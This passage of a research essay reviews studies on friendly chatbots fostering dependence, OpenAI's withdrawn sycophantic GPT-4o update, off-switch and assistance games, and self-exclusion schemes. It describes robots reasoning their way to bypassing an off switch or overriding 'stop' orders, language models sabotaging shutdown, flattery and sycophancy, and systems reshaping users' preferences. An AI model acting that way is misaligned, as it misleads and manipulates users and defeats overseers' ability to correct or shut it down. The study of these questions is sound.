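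This resembles Li's addict, except that the machine supplies encouragement instead of the drug. The study shows that a developer who checks only a model's average behaviour could miss serious harm to a small group. It doesn't show how often such training goes wrong, because the researchers designed some users to reward bad advice and gave them traits that marked them as gullible or overdependent.

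### A month of weekday conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of how people's approval of a friendly model changes with use. The trials involved a total of 3,534 British adults and used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model.

To control the model's friendliness, Kirk and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that distinguishes replies that seek a relationship with the user from those that avoid one. Relationship-seeking replies might include jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience or signs of interest in the user's life. Adding this direction (a "steering vector") to the model's activity made it friendlier, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions of the model by multiplying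 the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily friendlier as the multiplier increased and remained coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a version and to either personal and emotional topics or debates about British policy. They also randomised whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

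The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones in the four-week trial. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, average over the month | no clear difference |
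| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | 6 points higher |
| Feeling that the model understood them | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after the month | no clear difference |

The gap in engagingness narrowed because, with each conversation, the friendlier versions lost about 0.17 points and the colder ones gained about 0.19. Sadness at parting rose in every group, by about two points a week on average, and rose faster with friendlier versions. People felt less understood as the weeks went on, and this decline was steeper with friendlier versions. A single session had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later.

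The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. The estimated difference in emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A month of friendlier conversation therefore probably made little difference to the average participant's emotional health, though it could have helped or harmed particular people.

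### What first impressions get wrong

Kirk and colleagues infer that the short-term preferences developers typically train on systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this for engagingness, where the friendlier versions lost nearly two-thirds of their initial advantage but were still ahead after 20 conversations. A developer choosing only between a warm model and a cold one would make the same choice using first-day or last-day ratings.

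The overestimate matters when warmth competes with something else that users value. Suppose a developer must choose between a warmer model and a franker one, and users value frankness at a steady six points. Using ratings from the first day, the developer would choose warmth, which scores 11 points. By the twentieth day warmth scores only four, so the developer would choose frankness. This conflict is realistic because steering the model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than Kirk and colleagues used in the trials.

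Training on immediate ratings would not necessarily produce the friendliest model possible, because participants liked the version at 0.5 best, more than the one at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the trial's scale, roughly halfway between the unsteered Llama and the version that people liked most and became most attached to.

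Most of the differences in the trial were modest, and they came from one model, much smaller than the leading ones, in conversations whose length and general subject the researchers had set. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so their daily return is weak evidence that they wanted to talk to the model. Outside the trial, people would stop using a chatbot that bored them and might talk for hours to one they enjoyed. Payment can't easily explain the differences between versions, because everyone received it. But the trial didn't compare a model trained on early ratings with one trained on late ratings, so the conclusion about training remains an inference.

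### Missing a chatbot and depending on it

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as showing that wanting can diverge from liking, as in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. They classified participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants. Another 23% liked the model less but became sadder to part from it, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more showed this pattern.

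That estimate implies rates of roughly 25% with the friendlier versions and 21% with the colder ones, so friendliness accounts for only a small part of the pattern. The effect was stronger when people discussed emotional topics with a friendlier version, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who debated policy with a colder one. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so it can include someone whose liking fell very slightly.

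Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and people can feel the same at the end of an evening class. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment often deepens in healthy human relationships as early excitement fades, but they think this case is different because participants felt less understood over time and their health didn't improve. The first reason is fairly persuasive, but the second is weaker because a new human friend who talked to someone for ten minutes a day might not improve their mental health within a month either.

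At the end, participants could also choose to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did. People who had used it for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had used it once, though Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Overall, participants did not say goodbye more often to friendlier versions than to colder ones.

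None of these measures shows an inner conflict, which would require participants to wish they were not drawn to the chatbot. Someone who plans to seek AI companionship may be happy about it. But the trial is evidence that using a friendly model can change what people want. A developer that then learned from these people's choices would find more demand for friendly models, partly because using its own model had increased that demand.

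Other research gives a mixed picture. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but more problematic use. Some of them might consider this trade-off worthwhile. It would be less worthwhile if the chatbot replaced other company, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less interaction with other people.

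### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

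The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

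Before the full release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. It chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

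OpenAI recognised the problem within days, partly through user feedback, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial the appeal faded gradually. People can like individual replies and still object once they notice that the model flatters everyone.

Sharma and colleagues have more direct evidence about regret. They analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation risked distorting their beliefs or when they handed Claude a decision that depended on their own values. But they gave one much less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that appeared to conflict with their values, such as sending a message it had written to a partner or relative. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, some users who had sent messages written by Claude said "I regretted it instantly"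 or "it wasn't me".

The ratings are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. In the larger sample, even the most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Still, a rating given before someone sends a message can't reflect how they will feel about it afterwards.

A better preference model might correct for this, so Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts inviting Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random. Unlike users' thumbs-up ratings, the preference model did not favour such replies, but it did not reliably steer Claude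 away from them either.

### Reliance that a user would endorse

Anthropic now says it wants Claude to consider what users would think of their own reliance on it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide Claude's training, Askell and Carlsmith define acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, since people return to such friends because they add value to their lives, not out of compulsion.

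This standard is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition, because it depends on whether the user wants to be moved by the desire to return. Claude usually has to guess this from a conversation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it needs assumptions to do so. The constitution provides some that do not come from the user's behaviour, such as that flattery and isolation are generally bad for people and that moralising is disrespectful. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own replies, so that Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback.

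OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The Model Spec also discourages sycophancy, as OpenAI pointed out after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Search Engine Journal reports that in October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to discourage "emotional reliance", which it defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. When the model detects this, it should encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI said the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. This is evidence that the model follows the policy more closely, but not that users are better off.

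*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) independently compared developers' models. One AI model played four lonely or needy users, who began with ordinary requests and in most conversations became steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges. Two AI judges, one of them the same model that had played the users, then scored each reply from 0 (maintaining boundaries) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment). Across 800 conversations, Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's 0.39 and 0.40, Google's 0.80 and 0.82, and xAI's 0.82 and 0.99. Models from the same developer scored similarly whatever their size, which suggests that developers' training choices matter.

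The main judge was the version of Claude that had played the users, and it might have favoured Anthropic. But a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order. The size of the differences is much less certain. The highest average was about seven times the lowest in Claude's scores, but only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. The judges also disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether a particular kind of pressure had made a model significantly more encouraging.

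These results don't show that the 2026 constitution works. The model with the lowest score, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in 2025, before Anthropic published it, though the company may already have been training on similar principles. *CoMPASS* also measures whether a model sets boundaries, not whether a real user would endorse the relationship after months of use. A model could score well by being cold to everyone, which has its own drawbacks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

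## A robot choosing between an order and its own estimate

Sometimes a person tells a machine outright that it is doing the wrong thing. A man says "stop" to a robot that has watched him take a drug for months, or a driver takes the wheel because her car is going too fast in the snow. The machine then has to decide whether one order is better evidence of what the person wants than everything it has seen before. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley have studied this decision mathematically since 2016. They found that a machine unsure of what a person wants has a good reason to let the person stop it, but this reason weakens as the machine learns.

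### A game with one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, proposed the assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows. Because the reward is the person's, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can learn that the person values coffee without trying to get coffee for itself. The robot begins with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

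The person may act differently because the robot is learning from her. In one example, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If she did the same with the robot watching, it would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

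The person in the game can teach the robot but can't change her mind, because her reward function stays the same throughout. The model also gives her only one reward function, so it can't separately represent a wish not to be moved by one of her desires.

### Why an unsure robot waits

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined whether the same is true of a robot in an assistance game. Their robot is considering an action and has three choices: it can act at once, bypassing the switch; it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

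Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, she gains 2 on average. If it waits for her decision and she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so she gains 6 on average. If she errs 30% of the time, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 3. If she errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once.

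| Robot's confidence that the action is good | How often the person errs | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 97% | 10% | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 97% | 2% | 9.4 | 9.5 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting for the person's decision is better if the person errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for someone who makes no errors, however confident the robot is. In their model of people who do err, people make fewer errors when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

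A robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's objective is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

### How a long record makes "stop" look like a mistake

The same reasoning can work against the man whose machine supplies his drug. Suppose the robot is 97% confident from his past behaviour that he wants it. Even if he errs only 10% of the time, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 8.7, so the robot gives him the drug without letting him refuse. If he says "stop" anyway, the probability that he doesn't want the drug rises from 3% to 22%. The robot still considers it 78% likely that he wants the drug and said "stop" by mistake, so it overrides him.

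The robot may also misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. If it is convinced that he wants the drug, it will count every "stop" as an error, so the more often he says it, the less reliable he will seem.

The result depends on how much weight the robot gives to the harm it might do. In the example, forcing the drug on an unwilling man does him 10 units of harm, the same amount a willing man gains from it. If the harm were more than about 36, the robot should obey, even at 97% confidence.

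A robot that assumed craving drives the man's choices might be only 50% confident. Acting would then be worth 0 on average, while waiting for him to decide would be worth 4 if he errs 10% of the time.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and that too much uncertainty did more harm when the robots had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

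### What a person loses if a robot always obeys

A robot that always obeys carries out mistaken orders too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that acts on the preferences it infers. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its value to her depends on how much weight she gives each feature. She knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot that infers preferences estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if she has just ordered a different one.

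If a robot's model of a person is accurate, the best robot that acts on its own estimate of what she wants never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better if she sometimes errs. It obeys her less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If her orders are erratic, she eventually gains more from its disobedience, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants. This is an argument for acting on past behaviour, because the current order may be a mistake that many earlier orders can reveal.

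The argument fails if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose three options score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features in the model. The middle option is never the single best, however the robot weights those features. If the person orders the middle option for a reason the model can't represent, the robot will overrule her, even if this is her first order.

In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still learned to do as well as possible. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few. For an addict, the missing feature might be how he feels about being driven by his craving. A robot that considers only the pleasure and price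 of the drug can't represent that feeling, so it may treat his order to stop as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it also finds the weights that make that order most probable, ignoring all other orders, and calculates what it would have done using those weights. With a complete list of features, some set of weights can justify almost any single order, so the robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If mismatches are common, the list is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

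The check would not help a man who takes a drug contentedly for a year and then decides to quit. His first ten orders are all for the drug, and a model that includes only pleasure and price fits them perfectly. The model also assumes that his weights never change, so his first orders to stop will look like errors. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

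### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a robot's uncertainty protects people only while it is still learning. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, sets out the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose research centre is CHAI.

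A capable robot can disable its off switch, keep studying the person until it knows what she wants, and then act. The off-switch game leaves out this option. In the earlier example, waiting for a person who errs 30% of the time was worth 3. If the robot could find out whether the action was good, it could get 6 without her permission. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision.

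If the robot learns correctly, its resistance may do her no harm, because she actually gains the 6. The danger is that it finishes learning and is wrong. The post describes a hypothetical robot that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it has asked them their favourite colour, it has no further reason to listen to their objections.

Russell replies that a robot could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A sensible design would begin with a wide range of possibilities and narrow them gradually. He also points out that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so the robot should ask permission for that too unless it is certain that observing is harmless. If its final estimate were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they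 would probably still be much better off than without the robot.

Yudkowsky answers that the robot will stop learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which may be well before it is certain. It will then act on an average of the remaining possibilities. He expects any learning rule that anyone can currently write down to produce an average disastrously far from what people value. A robot with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but they still couldn't switch it off.

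The post concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The addict's machine suggests that this can happen without a design as strange as the paperclip one. After 100 evenings, it was almost certain that he wanted the drug. Russell could fairly say that its designers should have allowed for craving. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the designers would have to get such assumptions right themselves, because further observation can't correct wrong ones.

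Russell's position is stronger when people change their minds, because the robot then never finishes learning. If it allows a 1% chance each day that the man's preference has changed, it can't begin any day more than 99% confident of what he wants. This protects him only a little, because when the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that is 99% confident will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

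### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A robot can have a reason to bypass even a person who never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with code for deleting a person's files. The code works on only one version of her operating system, either the old or the new. The robot knows which version the code is for, and the person knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

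| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | gains 3 | loses 5 |
| New version | loses 1 | gains 5 |

If the robot always waits for approval, a person with the old system refuses, because agreeing would lose her 1 on average, while a person with the new system agrees. The average gain across all four cases is then 1. The average gain rises to 1.75 if the robot runs code for the old system without asking and waits only when it has code for the new one. Bypassing the person is worthwhile because running old code on the new system does little harm.

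If the robot could tell the person everything it had observed, it could safely leave the decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes makes the best robot defer less. They assume she is perfectly rational, so these problems would arise even without cravings or mistakes.

### Treating an action as a message

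How a robot interprets a person's actions can determine whether she can correct it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with a building task. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds another block, and then the robot adds one. She wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

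Suppose she wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as she would alone. Someone who wanted the second shape could start in either place and would choose the side half the time, so her move only doubles the odds that she wants the first shape. If the robot's initial estimate of that probability was 20%, it rises to 33%, and the robot puts its block on top, completing the wrong shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot's initial estimate that she wants the second shape is above two-thirds, neither starting move can prevent the mistake.

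Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative is a robot that assumes she is choosing her move to inform it. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt. If she puts the block at the side, the robot becomes certain that she wants the first shape, however confident it was before.

This robot will make a mistake if she wants the second shape and puts her block at the side without thinking about how the robot will interpret it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this concern but argue that a more responsive robot still gives people more control. That seems right for an order such as "stop", because people usually say it to be understood. Their proof covers only tasks in which the person can signal every goal without giving anything up.

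### Giving "stop" priority over everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot will remain under the control of a person who sometimes errs only if it tracks how unsure it is about what she wants. A system that produces a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition. They also show that people can seem less reliable than they are. Someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and the robot will interpret this as error. In the off-switch game, that would give it less reason to obey her.

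Benavoli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The researchers' solution is to rank obeying a shutdown order above every other goal, so that no gain on other goals can outweigh it. If the addict's robot ranked "stop" this way, it would obey him whether it was 60% or 97% confident that he wanted the drug.

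The disadvantage is that the toddler's car would have to obey as well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specific circumstances, which would let designers require a car to obey an adult passenger without requiring it to obey a toddler.

### Preferences that change every round

In most of these models, the person has one fixed set of preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets those preferences change every round. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the robot responds, and both learn how well the result satisfied her. The robot uses past rounds to learn how best to respond to each of her actions, so it doesn't have to assume that she wants today what she wanted yesterday. If Ana asks for the novel, the robot needs to know what she means by that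 request, and her 80 nights with the phone matter much less.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for such games. Over many rounds, the person and the robot achieve on average at least about 63% of what they could have achieved with the best fixed way of signalling and responding. Halving the shortfall from this level can take 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the person and the robot agree on a code in advance. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

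The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning method too, and the robot to find out after each round how satisfied she was. An addict's robot would need a way to decide whether to measure satisfaction by his relief when he takes the drug or his regret the next morning. The guarantee also assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what the robot has done, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what a robot can learn without that assumption. The assumption fails when a drug strengthens a craving, or when a friendly chatbot makes people want more of its company.

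## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

A robot that gives "stop" priority over everything else follows the person's latest order, but people sometimes ask a machine in advance not to do that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

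When the addict refused the drug his machine supplied, there was a good case for letting his refusal count for more than his past choices. Alice's earlier wish should count for much more than a record of past choices, because it was about this very request. She expected to ask for fast food one day and wanted the assistant to say no. If the assistant gives in the first time she asks, her instruction will have had no effect.

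But she may have recovered. If her doctor has told her she can eat what she likes, she has changed her mind, and the assistant would be enforcing a rule that nobody wants any more. If she is just hungry and still wishes she didn't give in to fast food, she is conflicted, and the assistant is doing what she asked when it refuses.

### Gamblers who bar themselves

Gambling regulators deal with Alice's problem on a large scale. In a self-exclusion scheme, a gambler asks betting companies not to let him bet for a set period, knowing that he may want to before it ends. British gambling businesses must take part in an online scheme called Gamstop, according to the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP*. Gamstop (2026) reported in July 2026 that 614,738 people were currently excluded and that more than half of them had chosen the longest term, five years.

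Gamstop also offers terms of six months and one year, and a five-year term that renews automatically unless the gambler switches off renewal in its last six months. Gamstop never ends an exclusion early. After the term ends, the exclusion stays in place for another seven years unless he phones to end it (Gamstop, *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it*). Gamstop then waits at least 24 hours before lifting the exclusion, in case he changes his mind.

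Australia's scheme, BetStop, is more flexible. A gambler can exclude himself for between three months and a lifetime. He can extend the term at any time but can't shorten it. After three months he can apply to leave, but ACMA, the communications regulator, requires a legal declaration that he has had counselling or advice about the decision from a counsellor, psychologist or doctor. He can also name a support person, whom the scheme contacts if he tries to cancel early, according to BetStop's *What to expect*. By the end of 2025, 54,859 people had registered and 35,135 were still excluded, according to ACMA's *BetStop* (2026). The other 19,724 had either completed their term or cancelled early, but the figures don't separate the two.

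Gamstop protects a gambler from every craving during his term, but it also binds him for up to five years if he really changes his mind. That seems tolerable when all he loses is online betting. BetStop lets him act on a lasting change of mind but makes it hard to act on a craving.

A waiting period can help to tell a craving from a lasting change of mind. Suppose 100 people ask to start betting again, 80 because of a craving and 20 because they have changed their minds for good. If one craving in ten survives a three-day wait and all the changes of mind do, 28 people will ask again, and 20 of them (71%) will have changed their minds. Most British banks already make customers wait 48 or 72 hours before a request to switch off a block on gambling payments takes effect. Similarly, an assistant could refuse Alice's burger tonight and ask her tomorrow whether she wants to cancel the rule.

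People also seem to bar themselves from gambling once the temptation has passed. During the 2026 World Cup, registrations with Gamstop typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. This fits Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, in which a person makes plans in a cold mode and breaks them in a hot one. However, someone who has just lost money on a match may also be in a temporary mood, which is a reason to offer short exclusions as well as long ones.

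The schemes appear to help. In a 2024 evaluation by the research company Ipsos, three-quarters of the Gamstop users surveyed no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all, although many still felt the urge, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*. These are users' own reports, and people who register already want to change. Those who had chosen a five-year exclusion were more likely to have stopped altogether, but they may have been more determined to begin with. Gamstop (2024) reports that 55% had registered to stop gambling online altogether and 51% to spend less on it. Some of those who wanted to spend less may not have wanted a complete ban.

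Some exclusion programmes are also easy to get round. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a multi-venue programme in which about a third of participants gambled somewhere they had barred themselves from. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* reports that people with gambling problems underuse such programmes, which often don't cover foreign operators. In *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, some Swedes who had excluded themselves asked for clearer obstacles to gambling again once their exclusion ended.

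One study in *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* found that 20.5% of excluded gamblers stopped altogether and another 66.5% cut down, with similar reductions whether they had excluded themselves or someone else had excluded them. So if self-exclusion is more acceptable than a ban imposed by others, it must be because the gambler asked for it, not because it works better. This means his earlier wish has some authority of its own.

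### Whether past desires count

Philosophers disagree about how much authority past preferences have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wants this, and his old desire hardly seems to give him a reason to write poems now. But many people think their future desires give them reasons now, and Parfit challenges them to explain why past desires should be different.

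Another of Parfit's cases is closer to Alice's. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she could plausibly feel bound to the young man, as if the older one were someone else with no power to release her. Her reason for keeping the promise is stronger than the assistant's reason for refusing Alice, since the peasants also stand to lose. But the nobleman's ideals have changed, while Alice may still want to be healthy.

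R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished what a person now wants for now, what she now wants for later, and what she will want later for that time. In his view, prudence means satisfying the first and third. Alice's instruction was of the second kind, so it would have no weight of its own. The burger could still be the wrong choice, because what she will want tomorrow morning for tomorrow morning also counts, and that may include not feeling ill.

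Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that a person whose values change should take a weighted average of what her different selves value. Suppose the burger is worth −6 to the Alice who gave the instruction and 4 to the Alice who is asking for it. With equal weights, the average is −1, so the assistant should refuse. If the present Alice has more than 60% of the weight, the average is positive and the assistant should order the burger.

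Carroll and colleagues think this is a real advance but raise two difficulties. If Alice reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. With equal weights in the morning, she would plan to skip the burger, but with 70% of the weight on her present self in the evening, she would order it. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values, because what Alice thinks of the burger tonight may already reflect how much she cares about her earlier wish. Other philosophers, including Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul, doubt that a choice that will change someone's values can have a rational basis.

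### A machine that can change the preferences it serves

Alice's assistant might also change what she prefers, as friendly chatbots seem to do to their users. In a second version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

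Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts step by step. In the ordinary model, one reward function scores every step. In theirs, the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's action a can change both the outside world s and the person:

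next s, next θ ~ T(s, θ, a)

reward according to θ = R_θ(s, a, next s)

Here T gives the probabilities of what happens next. The model doesn't specify which θ to use when evaluating each step, so a designer has to decide. Because θ includes moods, becoming hungry and adopting new values both count as changes in Alice's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is odd to call hunger a change in someone's reward function, but point out that current methods of learning preferences can't reliably distinguish it from a change in values.

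The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, but changes back if it stops.

| Bob's state | Score if the feed leaves him alone | Score if it shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. Over N steps, leaving him alone scores 10N. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100N − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30). A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he is strongly opposed to it at the start.

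Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, the system can switch him permanently from the first to the second, and he would then give it higher scores on average in the long run. A system that maximises the sum of his moment-by-moment scores will always make the switch if it plans far enough ahead. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when he clicks.

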